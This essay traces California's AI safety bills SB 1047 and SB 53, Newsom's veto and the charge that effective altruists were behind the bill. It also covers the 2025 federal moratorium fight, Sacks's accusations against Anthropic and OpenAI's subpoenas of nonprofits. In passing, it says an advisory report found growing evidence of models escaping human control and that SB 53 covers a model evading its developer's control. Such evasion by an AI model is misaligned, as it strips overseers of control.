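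The reply works less well for Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist some call the "godmother of AI". In a Fortune article opposing SB 1047, she argued that its shutdown requirement would badly damage open-source AI. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes a passage pointing out that Fortune did not mention that she had founded a billion-dollar start-up with backing from a16z. Readers would have seen her as a distinguished academic, much as legislators saw Hendrycks as the director of a charity. Members of Congress later cited her article, and Newsom chose her as an adviser on AI after he vetoed the bill.

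Li's position resembled Hendrycks's in most respects. Her company might have become subject to the bill if it grew large enough, and one of its main backers was campaigning against the bill, so she had both a potential and an apparent conflict of interest. The quoted passage contains no evidence that a16z influenced what she wrote, and many academics without start-ups shared her concern about open models. She also had less control over the bill than Hendrycks, whose organisation had helped to draft it, and that is a reason to expect more from him, such as giving up his stake. Li could not easily have divested from a company she was running, but she or Fortune could have told readers about it in a sentence.

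## August and September 2024: congressional Democrats and the veto

In August 2024, while technology firms were still writing to state officials, several California Democrats in Congress publicly opposed SB 1047. Newsom had more reason to listen to them than to venture capitalists, because they belonged to his party and one of them, Nancy Pelosi, was close to him. If the charge that SB 1047 was an effective-altruist bill influenced his decision, there might be evidence of that in their letters or his veto message.

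### Letters and statements from Congress

Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose and was the most senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). Her main complaint was that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and developers did not yet have the standard tests needed to judge whether a model could cause a critical harm. She also thought the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs.

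Critics on the left had complained since 2023 that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, and some blamed Open Philanthropy's money. Lofgren made the same complaint but did not mention effective altruism, the Center for AI Safety or any donor. She told Wiener she was confident of his good intentions, and she supported CalCompute and the protection for whistleblowers.

Some of Lofgren's points about the bill's text were wrong or overstated. She wrote that it required companies to follow voluntary guidance that did not yet exist. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* replied that the guidance did exist and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. Transformer was right on the second point, since the June text required developers only to consider such guidance. Lofgren had a better case on whether the guidance existed. The federal standards institute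 had published a general framework for managing AI risk, but that is very different from a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

She also predicted that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system that its developer could switch off, but start-ups already build on models run by companies that can cut off their access. Her warning about open models was stronger. She shared the fear that the bill would discourage developers from releasing them, and a federal report in July had advised the government to monitor them for now and not restrict them.

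On 15 August eight House Democrats wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) names them as Lofgren, Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. They repeated Lofgren's objection about evidence and argued that the bill would put California's economy at risk for "very little public safety benefit". They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Neither outlet quotes anything from the letter about effective altruism or the sponsors.

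Wiener announced his last large set of amendments the same day. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas, that the bill had improved but that he should still stop it. They welcomed the new duty to publish safety information, but argued that the way to prevent chemical or biological attacks was to control the physical tools an attacker needs, because a Californian could still download a model released in another state. They also worried that if only a few large AI companies had to comply, those companies would influence the regulator to protect their own power. This concern about regulatory capture was directed at the companies rather than the bill's sponsors.

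In their footnotes, Lofgren and Eshoo cited testimony that the linguist Emily Bender had given the science committee in October 2023, which they said contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. They also cited a paper co-written by Deborah Raji, who had questioned Open Philanthropy's motives over licensing, but only to show that researchers disagreed about what AI safety covers. Their staff had consulted venture capitalists, among others, so the two may well have heard the charge that this was an effective-altruist bill, but they had separate, academic reasons to doubt it.

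Khanna, who represented part of Silicon Valley, had issued his own statement on 13 August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047*. Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reports that he warned the bill would punish entrepreneurs without dealing with legitimate concerns about AI. It reports no comment from him on the sponsors.

Pelosi followed on 16 August with a statement calling for legislation to help small entrepreneurs and universities, rather than big technology companies, dominate AI. On the radio the day after the Assembly vote, she called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed", as quoted in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. She did not name the people who had advised Wiener, though "ill-informed" could be taken as a remark about them. She also denied a Politico report that she was trying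 to weaken Wiener before he ran against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. London Breed, San Francisco's mayor and a longtime ally of Wiener, wrote separately that the bill needed more work and might add unnecessary bureaucracy.

Opponents also cited a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI. R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* quoted his warning against rules that focus "on mechanisms instead of on outcomes", and The American Spectator's *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen* used the same principle. A law that regulates models by size conflicts with that principle. But neither publication quoted Obernolte on SB 1047 itself, so they don't show that he campaigned against the bill.

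Nearly all of these critics vouched for Wiener's motives. *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from SIIA and other trade groups, did too, beginning its case with the words "while well intentioned". People who made the effective-altruist charge, by contrast, were asking others to distrust the intentions behind the bill. Politicians have reasons to be polite to a colleague in public, however, and may have spoken differently in private.

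### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then praised the legislature's other AI bills for dealing with current risks, in which he included misinformation and threats to privacy and critical infrastructure. The last example fits awkwardly, because SB 1047 also dealt with attacks on critical infrastructure.

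Newsom first objected to using a model's size to decide who had to comply. A law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. Casado had said much the same on a podcast in August. The point is sound, but it supports a broader law, which would have reached the small developers that Casado and his allies wanted to spare. The bill's size threshold also had a practical purpose that Newsom did not discuss. If new dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, it makes sense for a regulator with few staff to start with those.

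Newsom's second objection was that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating by use suits a harm such as biased hiring, where software that would be harmless in a game can unfairly deny someone a job. It suits weapons less well, because a person who wanted help with a pathogen could ask an ordinary chatbot at home. Newsom was right that the developer of a covered model would have had the same duties even if its customers only summarised emails with it, though the developer would have tested the model as a whole rather than each use.

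Regulating AI by its use would not necessarily have been easier on business. A separate bill on discrimination by AI systems failed in the same session. Nearly 100 companies had opposed it, including a health insurer, a dating app and a drug maker, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

Newsom's third objection was about evidence. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain the phrase, which presumably means a forecast based on measured trends in what AI can do. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The same eight words appear in Lofgren's letter of 7 August. This is some evidence that whoever drafted the veto message had read her letter, though officials do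 write like this and the match may be a coincidence.

Newsom disagreed with Lofgren about whether a state should act at all. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and also the view that California had no role where national security was involved. He agreed with Wiener, the bill's author, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He also did not mention open models, though Lofgren, Meta and a16z had all pressed the issue hard.

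Newsom's veto message mentions no sponsor or donor and does not use the words "effective altruism", "existential" or "extinction". His demand for evidence is consistent with the view that a speculative philosophy drove the bill's backers. His call to act before a catastrophe fits that view less well, because the sponsors also wanted to act early against a catastrophe that had never happened.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied to the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He complained that the message made the bill's duties sound heavier than they were, and said they mostly amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That fairly summarizes much of the final text, but it leaves out the yearly audits and the ban on releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

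### Newsom's remarks in September

Newsom had talked about the bill in mid-September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He appeared on stage with its chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's eldest child. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, Newsom said he wanted to maintain California's dominance and innovation. He also felt a duty to address the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he said he shared with many others, including the technology's biggest promoters. Krishnan, by contrast, had called the bill the product of an extremist school of thought.

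Newsom was more specific about the economic stakes, telling Benioff that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have a profound effect on the state's competitive strength. White and Korte (2024) quoted the remark in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, Politico's account of the bill's last weeks, and noted that he had made a similar argument against limits on self-driving trucks.

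Newsom had watched two AI leaders argue backstage at the conference over whether he should sign the bill. He later said that it had "created its own weather system" and that the decision on such a bill depended on how persuasive the last caller had been. He was probably half joking, but the comment suggests that people were still calling him and that he wanted both sides to think he was undecided. None of the quoted remarks is about the sponsors or their funders.

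### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom's record fits his stated reasons fairly well. He signed 17 AI-related bills that season, on deepfakes, data transparency, labelling and other subjects, as one would expect if he preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. His objection to regulating models by size looks less firm, because a year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which also used a computing threshold. He may have cared more about how burdensome SB 1047's duties were than about how the bill determined which companies had to meet them.

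Supporters of the bill mostly blamed donors and lobbyists. Consistent with that explanation, the opponents had money at stake and a way to reach the governor. White and Korte report that the opponents hired leading lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. Transformer named one of the lobbyists, Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant whom a16z had hired. Ron Conway, an investor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. Transformer wrote that Conway reportedly lobbied hard against the bill and seemed to threaten Wiener's career, but it gave no details of the threat.

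Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, but that published figure covers dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. It also stops at the end of June, two months before the legislature passed the bill, so it doesn't measure spending on the effort to get a veto.

Newsom sometimes sided against the technology industry. That year he signed a law to limit "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. But he also vetoed, for the second year in a row, a Teamsters-backed bill that would have required a human operator in self-driving trucks. He rejected that bill partly for the industry's sake, and it had nothing to do with effective altruism or existential risk, so he did not need any special suspicion of AI safety donors to veto SB 1047.

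The state's finances gave Newsom another reason, independent of campaign donations. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and the technology industry's booms and busts had recently taken the budget from a large surplus to a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from that industry.

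Pressure from Congress probably mattered too, though how much is unclear. Lofgren also contacted state legislators personally before a key vote, but the Assembly passed the bill 48–16, so her influence had limits. Newsom was easier to reach. He and Lofgren sat together at the Democratic convention a few days after the House letter, and Pelosi praised his decision within an hour of the veto. The veto message resembles Lofgren's letter, as one would expect if her arguments had influenced him or at least given him a respectable way to explain a decision he had made for other reasons.

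Lobbyists also used the members' letters. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cited the House Democrats in support of a veto and called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical". The influence of Congress is difficult to separate from that of the industry, because the industry had lobbied some of the members, or their staff had consulted it, and it then quoted them to the governor.

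Many people in Sacramento thought Newsom wanted to run for president. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had once worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone planning a campaign in the next four to eight years. No adviser's account or private memo has come out to show that this concern influenced Newsom. Ambition could also have given him a reason to sign the bill, since having signed a popular safety law might help a candidate. Stewart's argument works only if Newsom cared more about donors than about what voters thought of the bill. He may have, since donors would remember the veto and few voters would choose a president because of it.

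The effective-altruist charge has the least evidence behind it. If it had influenced Newsom, one might expect a public account of a question about who wrote the bill, a remark about outside money, or a former aide's recollection that the sponsors' connections had worried him, but none has appeared. White and Korte mention effective altruism once in a long article on how the bill died, in reference to the Center for AI Policy, which was not a sponsor. They describe the Center for AI Safety only as a sponsor. The Center for AI Policy's *Politico* (2024), a short notice about the article, reprinted the sentence mentioning effective altruism with the reference intact, so the group does not seem to have found it damaging.

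Private conversations could have gone differently. Conway and Kinney had access to Newsom, nobody has published what they told him, and a16z's lobbyist might have made points that the firm left out of its August letter. The charge could also have helped indirectly, by persuading investors that they were fighting a movement and not just a bill. But Google and Meta had plenty of commercial reasons to object, and they fought the bill with no sign that they needed the charge to motivate them.

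The donors' positions also did not fit the charge. Casado had named Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt among the rich men whose money, he said, spread fear of AI. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Hoffman praised his "leadership". Schmidt had given more than $100,000 to the anti-recall campaign that Conway also funded. The gift was unrelated to SB 1047, but it made one of the supposed funders of AI alarm a Newsom donor.

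Newsom probably vetoed the bill because he already wanted to protect California's AI industry, and a large part of that industry and several senior Democrats asked him to. The bill's dependence on model size also gave him an objection he could defend in public. His political ambitions may have made the choice easier.

### What the polls measured

The most useful poll is the jointly worded one in Astral Codex Ten, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. The joint wording matters because few people had read the bill, so most respondents would have been reacting to the description in the question. More people will support a bill described as preventing attacks with biological weapons than one described as fining start-ups.

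Support was higher, at nearly 80 per cent, in a national YouGov poll that Brice (2024) reported on the day of the veto in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Part of the difference may be because people outside California would benefit from safer models without any risk to their own state's economy. Newsom would also need their votes in a presidential race, so the result is slight evidence against the idea that he was following public opinion. The Pew Research Center had found a more general unease in 2023, when 52 per cent of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

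These figures do not measure whether anyone had heard the charge that effective altruists were behind the bill. A pollster would have to ask people directly, or tell half of them about the sponsors' funding and compare their answers with those of the rest. The 62 per cent does show that the charge had not turned most Californians against SB 1047. They may have heard it and not cared, but most people pay little attention to state bills, so they had probably never heard it.

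### How each side explained the result

Supporters of the bill blamed the tech industry for the veto. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed it to a pressure campaign by companies that did not want to be liable for the harm their models caused. Transformer said that Newsom had given in to billionaires because he could not afford to alienate them before a presidential run. Transformer's editor had ties to effective altruism, but many people without such ties said much the same. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". The scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, told KQED that the amendments had already weakened the bill, and that the veto showed Silicon Valley it could cause chaos without having to fix it.

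Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations. In a statement published by the California State Senate alongside Wiener's, Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble". Calvin also told Politico that the dispute had started inside the technology world but had grown beyond it, and that the bill's supporters had ended up facing an industry unused to real regulation.

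Supporters said that rich donors and a small circle of investors were behind the veto, much as opponents had said that rich donors and a small circle of believers were behind the bill. The supporters had somewhat better evidence, because Conway's donations and the lobbyists' ties involved Newsom, who made the decision. But they could not show that any donation or phone call had changed his mind.

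Opponents mostly credited Newsom's judgement. ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024) said the bill lacked a basis in evidence. R Street thought "policy pragmatism" had won, and told other states not to copy California. Lofgren repeated in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that rules for AI should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government.

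Andreessen came closest to calling SB 1047 an effective-altruist bill when he thanked Newsom on X for choosing growth and the "freedom to compute" over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". Newsom had not described the veto that way. On the day he issued it, he asked a group of academics to help design protections against AI's risks and promised to work with the legislature on a new bill.

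## 2025: the federal moratorium, SB 53 and the executive order

Donald Trump won the presidency five weeks after the veto, and two people who had argued against SB 1047 soon took jobs in his administration. In December 2024 Trump named Sriram Krishnan, who had called the bill the work of a "minor extremist school of thought", as a senior White House adviser on AI. Dean Ball, whose essay in Pirate Wires had made the fullest version of the charge, joined the White House science office in April 2025 and stayed until August.

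Neither Ball nor Krishnan seems to have done much in office to spread the charge. Ball helped write the administration's July AI Action Plan, which discouraged agencies from sending AI money to states with burdensome AI laws. But the plan also called for the government to test the most advanced models for national security risks, and it did not mention effective altruism. In October, Krishnan told AI safety groups on X that they should talk to people who use and sell AI in the real world. His complaint that they were out of touch was milder than what he had said on his podcast.

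David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the Trump White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went much further. At the end of May 2025, in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, an episode of the All-In Podcast, which he co-hosts, he granted that AI carried real risks but said people with an agenda were exaggerating them. His co-host Jason Calacanis cited an article claiming that a small group had put $1.6 billion into organisations that frightened the public. Sacks called these organisations "different fronts to basically the same underlying EA ideology" and said Open Philanthropy had given money to nearly all of them. Like Politico in 2023, he brought up the marriage between Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic's president. He said the aim was "global AI governance", which he thought looked a lot like President Biden's AI policy.

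The facts about Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's marriage are roughly right, but a common funder does not make hundreds of organisations into one campaign, and Sacks described their goals imprecisely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended SB 1047 against Newsom's veto message, reviewed the episode in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*. He objected that the hosts had accused Open Philanthropy and Anthropic of wanting to pause AI development, though neither wanted to, and that they had treated worries about lost jobs, biased software and human extinction as a single movement. The hosts had also emphasized the former Biden officials at Anthropic. Mowshowitz noted that Semafor, which first reported the hires, had found Republican-aligned policy staff there too.

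Sacks also made the charge partisan. In a post on X that Mowshowitz quotes, he warned Republicans about "Effective Altruist" billionaires with "a long history of funding left-wing causes and Trump hatred". Opponents of SB 1047 had little use for this argument in Sacramento, where Democrats held the governor's office and both houses of the legislature. In Washington, it presented AI safety to Republicans as a Democratic cause. Moskovitz is indeed a large donor to Democrats, but that has no bearing on whether a particular AI law is sensible.

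### The moratorium

House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and criminal penalties. It contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. SB 1047 had already been vetoed, but the moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing any successor.

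The House passed the whole package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, but the vote was a poor measure of members' views on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had.

A budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate must stick to fiscal matters, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, explains that the last drafts put broadband money at risk only for states that accepted a share of a new $500 million fund. A state could have kept its AI laws by turning the new money down. Two conservative commentators whom Bullock quotes pointed out that small rural states needed the grants, while California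 and New York could afford to refuse them and go on enforcing their laws. The measure would therefore have put the most pressure on Republican states and the least on California, whose laws its supporters most disliked.

Supporters of the moratorium made three main arguments. They said a company could not comply with fifty sets of rules, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, cited the thousand or so AI bills then before state legislatures. They also argued that delay would help China. Finally, they said a developer that trains one model for the whole country has to meet the strictest large state's standard, so California ends up setting rules for Texas. All three arguments had appeared in the 2024 letters from a16z, OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce, and none depends on who funded a bill's sponsors.

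The moratorium's opponents had little to do with effective altruism either. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May, listing state laws on deepfakes, spam calls and software that sets rents. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate in June to leave the states alone. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that had exceptions for laws like her state's, which protected musicians from AI copies of their voices. She withdrew her support within about a day because she thought the exceptions were too weak. Fox News later attributed the moratorium's collapse to Senate Republicans who wanted oversight to protect consumers and workers.

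On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The count overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. He blamed outside interests in a floor speech, naming China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that wanted "woke AI". A month before, Sacks had described effective altruists as the organisers of the whole campaign, but the widely quoted passage of Cruz's speech does not mention them.

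Some people with ties to the movement did fight the moratorium. Amodei argued in the New York Times that ten years was far too long for a technology changing this quickly, and Semafor reported that Anthropic's lobbying had angered the White House. But Semafor's writer doubted that the company could affect the outcome, and Mowshowitz agreed. Senators who worried about cloned singers or children's chatbots had their own reasons to oppose the moratorium.

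The effective-altruism charge was poorly suited to the moratorium fight because it could at most discredit laws about catastrophic risk. The moratorium would have suspended nearly every kind of AI law, including those that Republican states had passed for their own reasons. Mowshowitz noticed that the hosts of the All-In episode attacked effective altruists and then discussed Trump's bill at length without mentioning the moratorium. Its supporters relied mainly on arguments about a patchwork of state laws, China and California, and they lost to opponents who appealed to states' rights and consumer protection.

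### SB 53

Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice on the day he vetoed SB 1047. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that the state collect reports of dangerous incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. The group also said that evidence of models helping novices with weapons, and of models escaping human control, had grown since its March draft. Newsom had complained in 2024 that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and the advisers he chose had now provided one.

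Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January as a modest bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute. In July, after the Senate had removed the moratorium, he added disclosure rules based on the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
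| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow a protocol | Write, publish and follow a framework |
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Full shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
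| Largest fine | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers and CalCompute | Both | Both |
| Sponsors | CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project |

The most important provision of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped was the duty of reasonable care. Suppose a developer published a weak safety framework, followed it faithfully and then released a model that helped someone kill a hundred people. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that the company had been careless. Under SB 53, the company would have complied with the law, although victims could still sue it for ordinary negligence. SB 53 relies instead on the embarrassment of having to publish a weak framework.

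SB 53 focused on catastrophe at least as much as SB 1047 had. It defines "catastrophic risk" by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it expressly includes a model evading its developer's control. Anyone who had read SB 1047 as a disguised doomsday bill would have found that purpose less hidden in SB 53.

The change of sponsors is less significant than it looks. The CAIS Action Fund was no longer involved, and neither was Hendrycks, the target of the allegations about Gray Swan. But Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Action Fund, had moved to Encode, which helped draft SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The new sponsor, the Secure AI Project, had closer ties to effective altruism than Encode did. Its co-founder Nick Beckstead had been a programme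 officer at Open Philanthropy and had then run Bankman-Fried's main grant-making fund. Hendrycks's shares aside, Beckstead's career could have supported a stronger Pirate Wires-style article than the background of anyone connected with the 2024 bill.

Newsom signed and praised SB 53 despite its sponsors' connections to effective altruism, which is fairly good evidence that such links did not disqualify a bill in his eyes. It is much weaker evidence about whether being called an effective-altruist bill hurt SB 1047, because so much else had changed between the two bills. SB 53 required less of companies and followed advice that Newsom had commissioned. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, which it had never done for SB 1047, even after Wiener accepted many of its amendments. The big technology firms also resisted SB 53 less fiercely. Federal politics had changed too, and a Democratic governor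 with national ambitions could now present an AI safety law as California acting where Trump would not.

The simplest explanation for the changes in SB 53 is that Newsom had objected to the duties in SB 1047, and Wiener took most of them out. Dropping the CAIS Action Fund as a sponsor may also have been a concession to the charge of effective altruism, since opponents knew that group best. Nobody involved has said so, though, and the Gray Swan affair would have been reason enough to choose another sponsor.

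In August, after leaving the White House, Ball wrote that SB 53's drafters had respected technical reality and shown some legislative restraint. Once the text improved, the sponsors' beliefs seem to have bothered him much less than in 2024.

### Sacks and Anthropic

In 2024, Casado had struggled to name a "bootlegger", someone who would profit from SB 1047. Sacks named Anthropic, which had supported SB 53 and opposed the moratorium. Anthropic also had enough ties to Open Philanthropy to connect the new accusation with the earlier one about effective altruism.

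In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, wrote an essay about his fear of AI. He described it as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups.

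Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei issued a statement aligning the company with Vice President JD Vance's hopes for beneficial AI. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) covered both men's replies to Sacks.

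The revenue threshold is strong evidence against the claim that SB 53 burdened start-ups, because it exempted Anthropic's small rivals from the law's main rules. A narrower accusation would have been easier for Sacks to defend. Anthropic already published a safety policy much like the one SB 53 requires, so the law demanded little new work from it and somewhat more from its larger competitors. The law also let Anthropic advertise its caution. Those are ordinary commercial advantages, and legislators should take them into account when Anthropic testifies.

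The phrase "principally responsible" is wrong on almost any reading. Most of the thousand state bills dealt with issues such as deepfakes, hiring and chatbots for children. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the White House would complain about most, came from a different tradition, closer to that of the critics who had accused effective altruists of ignoring present harms.

Reid Hoffman is hard to fit into any version of the theory. He was said to fund AI alarm, but he had praised Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and in 2025 he defended Anthropic against a White House that disliked him for his donations to Democrats.

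On 3 November Andreessen's firm released a conversation with Sacks, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), and advertised it as exposing the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune that a week later Sacks blamed effective altruists again, claiming that "propaganda money" from what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm.

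His source on the money was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. She traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest, and describes the result as a top-down movement. Her map shows how concentrated the funding is, but not how the money affected public opinion. The poll cannot show that either, because China and the United States differ in many ways that affect how people answer questions about technology. For example, Chinese incomes have risen quickly along with new technology, and the Chinese government controls the press.

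Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better objection. He said that most people who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears that the billionaires pay to spread. If the campaign had worked as Sacks described, more Americans would probably mention extinction. Sacks had a partial answer, since he had already counted predictions of job losses as part of the same "influence operation" when Barack Obama shared an article about them. But if every worry about AI counts as the donors' work, the theory is very hard to test. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concerns and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work".

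### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI was also asking who funded its critics, and it could use the courts to find out because it was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left and now ran a rival company. Encode had sided with Musk on one question in the case, whether OpenAI should be allowed to become a more conventional for-profit business.

Calvin revealed on 10 October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door during dinner to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. In a thread that Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, he wrote that he had kept quiet until Newsom signed SB 53 because he did not want to distract from the bill. The company wanted documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and about Encode's contacts with Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none. "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him," he wrote of Musk.

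Encode had three employees, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, received a similar demand at its founder's home in Oklahoma. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about its restructuring. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven organisations had received subpoenas. One was the San Francisco Foundation, which is a long-established local charity and not an effective-altruist group.

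Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. He said Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit without being fully open about its position, which raised fair questions about who was behind it. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had earlier told the San Francisco Standard that the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest. Calvin told the Standard that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that people at Encode "just, like, actually care about this".

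A company that suspects a rival of paying its critics is entitled to ask about it in a lawsuit against that rival. It is harder to see why Musk's case required Encode's documents about SB 53, which Calvin said the subpoena also demanded. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to "gut" SB 53 through a letter to Newsom that proposed excusing companies that worked with the federal government on testing. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great". No evidence has emerged that Musk or Zuckerberg funded Encode.

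This accusation differed from the effective-altruist charge, although people often discussed the two together that October. OpenAI suspected commercial rivals, while Sacks suspected donors with an ideology and a company that shared it. However, *Why OpenAI Is Subpoenaing AI Nonprofits*, a newsletter republished by BitcoinEthereumNews, includes Moskovitz among the billionaires OpenAI's executives suspected. The known requests named only Musk and Zuckerberg, but a general question about Encode's funders would have covered Moskovitz too.

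Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, drew the opposite lesson about the coalition behind state AI laws. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she described it as an unlikely mixture of grieving mothers, conservative family groups, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. She has an interest in emphasising its breadth, but the mothers and family groups had not been prominent in 2024, and their arrival made it harder to describe support for AI regulation as the project of a few rich men.

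### The draft order and the signed order

After the defeat in the Senate, Republicans tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and the White House prepared to act without Congress. A draft executive order dated 19 November leaked almost at once. Transformer published it in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, and *Rumored Trump EO* transcribes it in full.

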